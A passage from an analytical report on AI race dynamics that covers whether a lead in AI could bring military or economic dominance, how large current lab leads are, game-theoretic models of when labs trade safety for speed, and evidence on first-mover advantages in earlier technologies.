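Advocates of racing usually assume that a large lead in AI would bring military dominance. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that such advocates rarely use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes instead of "robust military superiority", which falls short of world domination.

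The nuclear comparison also supports a more cautious view. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), participants disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing and much of its territory and army in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group within it could easily have done so.

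**Economic growth.** A leader might also come to dominate without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from a simple model in which AI and robots supply labour, so that a larger economy can build more workers and grows faster:

dY/dt = kY²

Suppose a country's output Y grows according to dY/dt = kY², where k is a constant, the same for every country. Output then goes to infinity at time 1/(kY₀), where Y₀ is output at the start. A country that starts out twice as large gets there in half the time, so the ratio of the largest economy's output to any other's would grow without limit.

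Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. A country would then need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain from AI would raise the American share to about 70%. No country can make everything it needs, but a leader could accept slower growth while it replaced its imports.

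Forethought finds copying a more serious obstacle. AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour to whoever owned factories and machines, most of which are outside the United States. For instance, an American AI might teach workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have the new technology. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through a group of allies extending today's controls on chip exports.

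A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying the leader would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument applies better to research methods than to products, because a buyer could still take apart a robot that AI had designed.

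A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson, writing for Forethought, imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest in nine months, the company would have to double its physical capital every month, since nine doublings multiply it by 512. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, because AI would be well past human level by then. He calls the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". His analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the company.

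*Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a leader and a follower that compete in AI capability, economic use of AI and computing power. In 40–60% of 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. These percentages depend on which assumptions the modeller chose to sample, so they are not probabilities, and the timing may be more informative. When AI that improves AI drove the gap, the gap took a median of about ten years to reach 100-fold, and as little as three in some runs. Superintelligence could therefore arrive years before economic dominance, leaving other countries some time to respond.

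But that response could fail if the follower waited too long. In the same simulation, the follower could try to slow the leader's research and growth in computing power. When the follower waited to do this until the leader's income was five times its own, it prevented a decisive gap in over 90% of the runs where the leader's advantage came from accumulated investment, but in only 12% of those where the advantage came from AI improving AI.

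A lab's own government could take away its lead by seizing the lab or its assets. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. Christiano argued in the 2014 discussion that a state would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm start taking other people's. He added that a firm with a $1 billion budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. Frontier labs are now much larger than that, so they would need a smaller rise to match them, but they are also much easier for a government to notice. A government would still need to recognise the danger in time, which would be difficult if takeoff lasted only a few weeks.

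A leader could lose its lead to sabotage by rival states. An attack that delayed it by three months would cancel a three-month lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states will sabotage one another's AI projects once they understand what is at stake, and that this threat could deter any of them from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat deters a leader only if it believes that rivals would detect its project and could damage it before it finished. This is easier to believe in a gradual takeoff than in one that happens within weeks inside existing data centres. The threat could also give a leader a reason to hide its progress.

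**Computing power.** *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the proposal, argues that if AI can do most jobs, the computing power available to run it will matter to an economy much as labour does today. A lab whose software is twice as good gets no more work done than a rival with twice as many chips, unless its system can do things the rival's cannot do at all. A rival that stole the leader's model would close the software gap immediately, but its own supply of chips would still limit how much work it could do with the model.

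### Current leads

The gap between the top US labs looks small. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A ranking does not give the gap in months, but a public lead over another US lab can last only weeks. In data from Epoch AI, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's best model at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later.

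Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 they trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

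Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to interpret:

- Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% in April.
- *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a Chinese state newspaper, gives about 3% in October and calls it the lowest on record.

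Stanford's April figure was already lower than both "records", so these numbers must come from different measures and do not form a single trend. A small percentage difference can also amount to a gap of several months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model scoring 3% lower would be between four and five points behind, or about four months.

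Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. Anyone with enough chips can start from these models, so a closed lab's lead over a new competitor may be no longer than four months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which would take about seven months to close at a rate of 14 points a year. The most likely reason the two estimates differ is that the best closed models improved unusually fast that spring, so open models were many points behind scores that the closed models had only recently reached.

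If takeoff lasts one to three years, a US lab seven months ahead of a Chinese lab would not finish takeoff before the Chinese lab started. The US lab could still gain a decisive advantage if most of the growth came in the last few months, as in Bostrom's example. A lead of a few weeks over another US lab could be decisive only if the last stage took just weeks.

### Why leads change and are hard to measure

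A lab's lead shrinks as its ideas spread to rivals. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them, and spies and hackers can steal other secrets. A lab can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Forethought points out that even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model spent more computing power on each answer. Publishing this made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A lab could protect its lead by keeping its best models private, but it would then lose the income from selling access to them.

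Being ahead can also make it easier to extend a lead. A leader can attract talented staff and investment more easily, and may lobby for rules that make it harder for others to compete. A rival that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them. Bostrom compares such a rival to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the riders ahead.

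US policy aims to widen the gap with China. Export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A US rule of November 2026 also covers this remote access. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be longer than the earlier average but well within the range since 2023. Slowing one Chinese lab may achieve little by itself. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

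All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but labs also have unreleased models. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have given Model 2 the general skills that a public product needs.

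The lead that matters most for takeoff is a lead in systems that do AI research, and labs have good reason to keep those systems private. Each lab knows what its own internal models can do but has to guess what its rivals' internal models can do. A lab that compares its best internal model with a rival's best public one will therefore tend to overestimate its lead.

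## When do race models favour cutting safety to win?

Researchers use race models to work out how much speed or performance a lab would give up to make its system safer if a rival might finish first. The models are simplified games, and researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

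A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because its own AI replaces a rival's equally safe one. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now ε more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

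s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. When μ is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (capped at 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping precautions and overtaking it. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

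The table shows the disaster risk calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, a team could make up for any shortfall in skill by dropping its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

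The risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut safety.

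In the model, only the winner's AI affects the world. The runner-up cannot keep its customers, catch up later or correct the winner's mistakes. This is similar to assuming a fast takeoff, so the model is weak evidence about how labs would behave in a gradual one, when second place would still be worth something and any of several labs' systems could cause a disaster.

### A worked example

The same payoffs can show when one lab should rush. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious lab has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster if it wins. Rushing raises its chance of winning to 70% and its risk of disaster if it wins to 30%. If the rival wins, the risk is 30% whether or not the first lab rushed.

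| | Own safe win | Rival's safe win | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Rushing, 30% risk | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Rushing, 50% risk | 35% | 21% | 44% |

If a lab values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and disaster at 0, caution is worth 0.80 − 0.35e and rushing at 30% risk is worth 0.70 − 0.21e. Rushing raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance that the rival wins safely by 14 points. It is better only if e is above 10/14, or about 0.71.

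If rushing raises the lab's own risk to 50%, caution is better for every value of e from 0 to 1. Rushing makes the lab more likely to win the race but lowers its chance of a safe win from 45% to 35%.

In this example, a lab gains from rushing only if its risk of disaster when it rushes is below about 16% plus 20 percentage points times e. For a lab that does not care who wins (e = 0), the limit is about 16%, and rushing below it makes sense because the lab would be replacing a more dangerous rival. The limit rises to about 36% for a lab that thinks a rival's win is as bad as disaster (e = 1).

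Whether rushing is better also depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's risk were 10%, rushing would be better only above e = 0.78, but if it were 60%, the threshold would fall to e = 0.5. Two labs may each believe that the other is the careless one, which would give both a reason to rush that they would not have if they judged each other more favourably.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival does not react. Suppose instead that it notices the rush and speeds up enough to bring both labs' chances of winning back to 50%, with each lab's risk at 30%. Rushing is then worth 0.70 − 0.35e, which is 0.10 less than caution at every value of e. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a crucial objection to racing is that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. The objection is weaker if takeoff is so fast that the opponent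 has no time to respond.

### How near the prize is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) varies the length of the race. Developers need W rounds of work to reach supremacy in some area of AI. In each round they share an income b from their current products, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize B. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a higher speed s, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. In each round, someone may also expose their conduct, in which case they lose that round's income. In the simulated population, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

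When the prize is near, B/W is much larger than b and speed matters most. If p is the probability of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe, safe conduct spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Developers as a group are better off being safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, unsafe conduct still takes over when p is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would gain if all developers were safe.

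When the prize is distant, income along the way matters more, and safe conduct persists if cutting safety is likely enough to cause a setback or be exposed. In the main example from Han and colleagues, income per round (b) is 4 and the prize (B) is 10,000, so the two carry equal weight in a race of 2,500 rounds. For long races with little risk, they find that developers are too careful. But they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so this conclusion does not apply to disasters that also hurt people outside the race.

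W measures how far off the prize is, so it relates more to timelines than to takeoff speed. For takeoff speed, it is more useful to compare the prize with the income a lab earns along the way. A lab that expects to sell ever better systems through a five-year takeoff has a lot of income to lose if customers stop trusting it. If nearly all the value comes in the last few weeks, the income before then hardly matters. Developers in the model don't change their behaviour as the prize gets closer, but real labs could. A lab's good safety record while the prize is distant is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave when the prize is near.

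### Rivals who fall behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At any point, each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. In the model, a disaster is worse than losing.

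The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance, but if enmity is high and it is fairly close, it gambles on a version it doesn't understand. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. The difference probably comes from the option to wait. Each team in that paper's model chooses once, so a leader with a small margin has to cut safety or lose. A state that can wait and is level with its rival still has a good chance of winning later without gambling. A fast takeoff would leave little time for waiting, so the one-shot model is a better guide to it.

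In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two governments and also find that a laggard can drive the race. A front-runner with a good chance of winning may prefer to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Both are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

Researchers have also tested racing behaviour in an experimental game and linked unsafe choices to being behind, according to the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. Two companies repeatedly choose between a safe move, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe one, which advances them by 1.5. Unsafe moves add to the risk of a setback, but only the company that is ahead faces that risk. A company that is behind therefore risks nothing by choosing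 unsafe moves unless it takes the lead, so the rules themselves may produce some of the effect.

In this game, it can take a large risk of a setback to deter a company from cutting safety. If both companies always play safe, each expects 59 points. A company that switches to unsafe play against a safe rival expects 121.6 points before accounting for a setback. Safe play by both is therefore stable only if the risk of a setback from constant unsafe play is above about 51%. Unsafe play by both is stable until that risk reaches 92%. Between 51% and 92%, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

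### Whether danger deters racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a worse disaster need not make racing less attractive. A shared disaster affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Players then race no matter how large the disaster would be.

Suppose the lab in the worked example faced a 30% risk of causing disaster whether it was careful or rushed, the same as its rival's. Disaster would then be 30% likely whatever the lab did, so rushing would be better at any e above zero. If caution lowers the risk, the chance of disaster differs between the two choices and has to be counted when comparing them. The argument therefore applies only to a lab that believes its own safety work makes no difference to the risk.

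*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion because firms in its model can control the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

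Let α be how strongly a firm's own development raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's development lowers them. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both keep level with the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. Starting from the threshold, joint racing is therefore worse for both firms when

hazard rate > (1 − g)(α − β)

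where the hazard rate is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same to them as the actual, changing one. To use invented numbers, if joint racing would make profits grow by 40% a year and g is one half, the hazard rate would have to exceed 20% a year.

Each firm might still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low hazard rates racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate rates both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high rates pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. The firms count only their own lost profits, so it takes a high risk to stop them from racing. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would hold back at a lower risk.

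Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. This matches the effect of extra teams in *Racing to the precipice*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have finished first, though, and a programme with no chance of winning gives the leaders little reason to hurry.

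### What a fast takeoff changes

A fast takeoff raises both e and the risk from rushing, which have opposite effects on the case for cutting safety. In the worked example, raising e from 0.5 to 1 lets the lab accept ten more percentage points of risk. If the shorter takeoff adds more than ten points to the risk of rushing, caution becomes more attractive overall.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two effects have the same cause. They think AI would probably have to improve extremely rapidly or discontinuously to give a state the decisive military advantage that advocates of racing expect. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects, or see defeat coming and interfere. But a sudden leap would also make control hardest, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far more powerful one, and there would be very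 little time to develop new ones. Losing control would also be most harmful then, since the system is assumed to be able to defeat the world's armies.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses a fast takeoff to argue for racing and then ignores it when estimating risk, but it does not settle which effect is larger. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so it cannot show whether the risk from rushing is 20% or 50%. A decisive advantage also depends less on a sudden leap than the paper suggests, since a leader might outgrow its rivals over several years, especially if it kept its research methods secret.

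They describe two other dangers that make winning less valuable. Sabotaging a rival's AI projects, as proposed under MAIM, could lead to a war between great powers. And even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people in the winning country enormous power over everyone else, which could end democracy there.

The worked example can include these dangers by lowering the value of the lab's own win. If rushing carries a 30% risk, it is the better choice only when a rival's safe win is worth less than about 29% as much as the lab's own. If war or a coup at home would reduce the value of the lab's own win from 1 to 0.7, the rival's safe win would have to be worth less than 0.2 for rushing to be the better choice.

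**A model with takeoff length in it.** Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that go through takeoff at the same time. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. A lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much the month reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk summed over the whole takeoff. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values for three labs, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. The threshold is so high partly because each lab counts only a third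 of the danger its own speed adds.

Gan then varies the length of takeoff while keeping κ the same. The first column of the table shows how long takeoff lasts if labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The other columns show the results when labs choose that share themselves, up to 95%.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Share the labs choose | Resulting takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
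|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% |

Labs race harder in a shorter takeoff because delay helps them less. An extra month gives them more safety knowledge but also means another month of running dangerous systems. At 50% research, the loss from that exposure is 6.4% a month in the nine-month takeoff and 2.6% in the 18-month one, while the benefit of the added knowledge is almost the same in both.

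The catastrophe figures are less informative than the research shares. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at 50% research, whatever the length of takeoff. This follows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. In the model, a short takeoff is therefore more dangerous than a long one only if labs choose to race harder. The model includes the pressure to race but omits the main reason for caution, which is that a short takeoff may be more dangerous in itself. It also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, so rushing looks better than it would if a finished system could still cause a disaster.

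**Safer methods can encourage speed.** Suppose a lab can release either a limited system with a 2% risk of disaster or a full one with a 20% risk, and it chooses the limited one. New safety research then cuts the full system's risk to 12%, and the lab decides to release that one instead. The research has raised the actual risk from 2% to 12%. These numbers are invented, but Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can backfire in this way when states had been avoiding the riskiest versions. In Gan's model the effect is smaller. If safety research were 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66%.

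### How bad would a rival's safe win be?

In the worked example, a lab rushes only if its e is above 0.71. A lab with e = 0.71 would be indifferent between a rival's certain safe win and a gamble with a 29% chance of its own safe win and a 71% chance of disaster for everyone. Such a strong preference is hard to defend when both labs are companies in the same country. The losing lab's staff and customers would survive a rival's safe win and would probably share in many of its benefits. The lab's founders might lose money, status and influence, but nobody else has much reason to accept a higher risk of disaster to prevent that.

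It helps to separate the two losses that e combines. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and of a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and they let the cost of disaster, C, be greater than 1. If disaster is worth −C on this scale, then

e = W/(1 + C)

Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), e is above 0.71 only when C is below 0.4. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, e is at most 0.5, and if it is nine times as bad, e is at most 0.1. A fast takeoff can raise W, but it cannot raise e much for someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than any defeat.

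The best case for a high e comes from people who fear an authoritarian winner. Aschenbrenner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A dictatorship with a decisive advantage might never fall, because no election, revolt or foreign power could remove it. If its rule were terrible and permanent, its winning the race safely might be nearly as bad as an AI disaster.

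Katzke and Futerman show how a government could justify building superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the government sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, it would choose to build. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

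People can outlive a tyranny, which favours Compton's view, but less so if AI could make the tyranny permanent. In the comments on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, one reader argues that a winning rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and might share many of their values. The reader also thinks most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce a good long-term future, though their political enemies could suffer badly in the short term. Those enemies would include the leaders who decide whether to race, so leaders may have a higher e than the people they govern.

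Fear of an authoritarian winner can justify more risk, but only up to a point. In the worked example, rushing is a mistake above a 36% risk even at e = 1. This justification also applies only to races that an authoritarian state might win. If a US lab is weeks ahead of another US lab and seven months ahead of a Chinese one, rushing may greatly extend its lead over the American rival but hardly change the chance that China wins. Its decision should then depend mainly on how bad the American rival's safe win would be.

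## Did being first pay in earlier technologies?

In race models, whoever finishes first is assumed to win a large prize. Business researchers have studied for decades whether first movers, the first companies to enter a new market, do better than those that follow.

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which gave this research its framework, proposed that entering a market first can help in three ways. A pioneer gains experience that lowers its costs or improves its product. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, before competitors arrive. And its customers may find it hard to switch. The paper also listed advantages of following. A later entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until it is clear what works, and use new technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. In 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery added a fourth advantage of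 entering first, network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Imitators can save money by free-riding on a pioneer's work. The 2012 chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. They had copied 60% of these innovations within four years.

### Pioneers that disappeared

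Early studies found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, far more than late entrants. But the main databases covered only surviving businesses and let them classify themselves. In one database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, reconstructed the history of 50 product categories and about 500 brands, using articles and books from the time where possible. They could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 categories. They also identified the early leader, the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

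| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In personal computers, for example, MITS was the first to sell, in 1975, but IBM entered in 1981 and led the market when the study appeared.

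The comparison is unfair to pioneers because early leaders are, by definition, companies that had already succeeded. Many others probably entered at the same time and failed, so the 8% figure does not show that entering later is safer. The pioneers' own record is more informative, and even those that survived averaged only a 19% market share.

These results depend partly on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a follower, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider Xerox the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. They also depend on how researchers measure success. In a 1997 review, 54 of 66 tests found an advantage for first movers. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), the reviewers found no advantage once they excluded tests based on market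 share and several other questionable methods.

Better companies may also be more likely to go first. In the hard-disk industry, early entry helped only companies that were already technologically strong. A lab that leads because it has the best researchers might therefore do just as well if it released its models a little later.

Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Such a temporary advantage has modest value in an ordinary market, but it could be decisive in an AI race if the leader used those years to make its position permanent.

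### Why fast change usually hurts pioneers

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla tried to explain why the studies disagree. In a 2005 article in Harvard Business Review, they argued that whether a company reliably gains an advantage from being first depends on the conditions. In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007), they set out two such conditions, how fast the technology changes and how fast the market changes. They expect first movers to keep their advantage when both change slowly, and to have trouble keeping it when both change fast.

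Rapid technical change makes the pioneer's experience less valuable, because much of it is with methods that are becoming obsolete. The pioneer may have contracts, factories and staff suited to the old technology, while a later entrant can start with the new one. Customers also lose a reason to stay, since they have to learn a new product whichever company they buy from.

Rapid market growth weakens the pioneer's advantage because no company can sign up all the good suppliers and customers when new ones keep appearing. Followers sell enough to gain experience quickly, and they can grow without taking customers from the pioneer. Most buyers are also new to the market, so they have no habit of buying from the pioneer.

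The evidence on technical change mostly supports this. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in non-durable goods, and they attribute the difference to faster technical change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained more from newer technology. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared more about quality, and better where customers cared more about variety. Buyers of AI care a lot about quality, at least for difficult work.

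Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested the theory on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008. In 1999, the average profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was 37% for pioneers and 4% for followers. By 2008, it was 39% for pioneers and 28% for followers. Some of this catching up would have happened anyway, because many followers had only recently built their networks.

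The researchers therefore estimated the effect of the switch to third-generation (3G) networks separately, controlling for each operator's earlier results and the number of competitors. Before 3G, being first added about 4.4 percentage points to an operator's margin in a given quarter, on top of what its previous margin predicted. After 3G arrived, it added about 1.6 points. The advantage in market share fell much less, from 1.39 to 1.27 points. Both advantages shrank, although UCLA Anderson Review describes them as disappearing. Faster market growth also reduced the pioneers' advantage in market share but had no clear effect on their profit advantage.

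### Why self-improvement could reverse this

According to one argument, a fast takeoff favours the leader because the same lead in months is worth more when capability doubles faster. Suarez and Lanzolla's theory seems to contradict this, because faster improvement can favour the follower in an ordinary market.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pioneer builds a factory around the best equipment available and cannot replace that equipment later. Outside suppliers double the quality of new equipment every two years, so a follower that enters four years later starts with equipment four times as good. If quality doubled every year, the follower's equipment would be 16 times as good.

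Fast change helps whoever gets the newest technology first. In this example, the follower gets it first because the technology comes from outside and the pioneer cannot easily adopt it. Recursive self-improvement instead favors the leader, whose own AI develops the next technology. Gomez and colleagues treat 3G as an outside change available to every operator, so they do not test what happens when a company's product speeds up the company's own research.

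The closest example from an earlier technology is probably Samsung's memory chips. Samsung was first to market with several successive generations. Each time, the high profits it earned before competitors arrived helped pay for developing the next generation, so it kept its lead through rapid technical change. A rival with enough outside money could have made the same investment, but money alone may not be enough to catch up with a lab whose AI does the research.

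Fast change therefore favours the leading lab only if most of its progress comes from its own systems, it can keep that progress from rivals, and it can move to new methods as quickly as a newcomer. Labs only partly meet these conditions today. On a simple reading, METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress implies that about 40% of that progress now depends on AI. Rivals have comparable AI systems and can also hire researchers and buy chips. Labs that sell access to their best models also give competitors a research tool. But a lab that trains new models every few months is less tied to old technology than a company with an expensive phone network.

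A discontinuity could still help a follower, because if capability depends on a few breakthroughs that any good lab might make, the second lab could make the next one first. When capability rises smoothly through accumulated work, the order of the labs may never change, however fast they go.

### When a small lead makes rivals give up

Economists have studied the same difference in patent races, where only the first company to make a discovery gets the patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues ask when a small head start is enough to make a rival quit.

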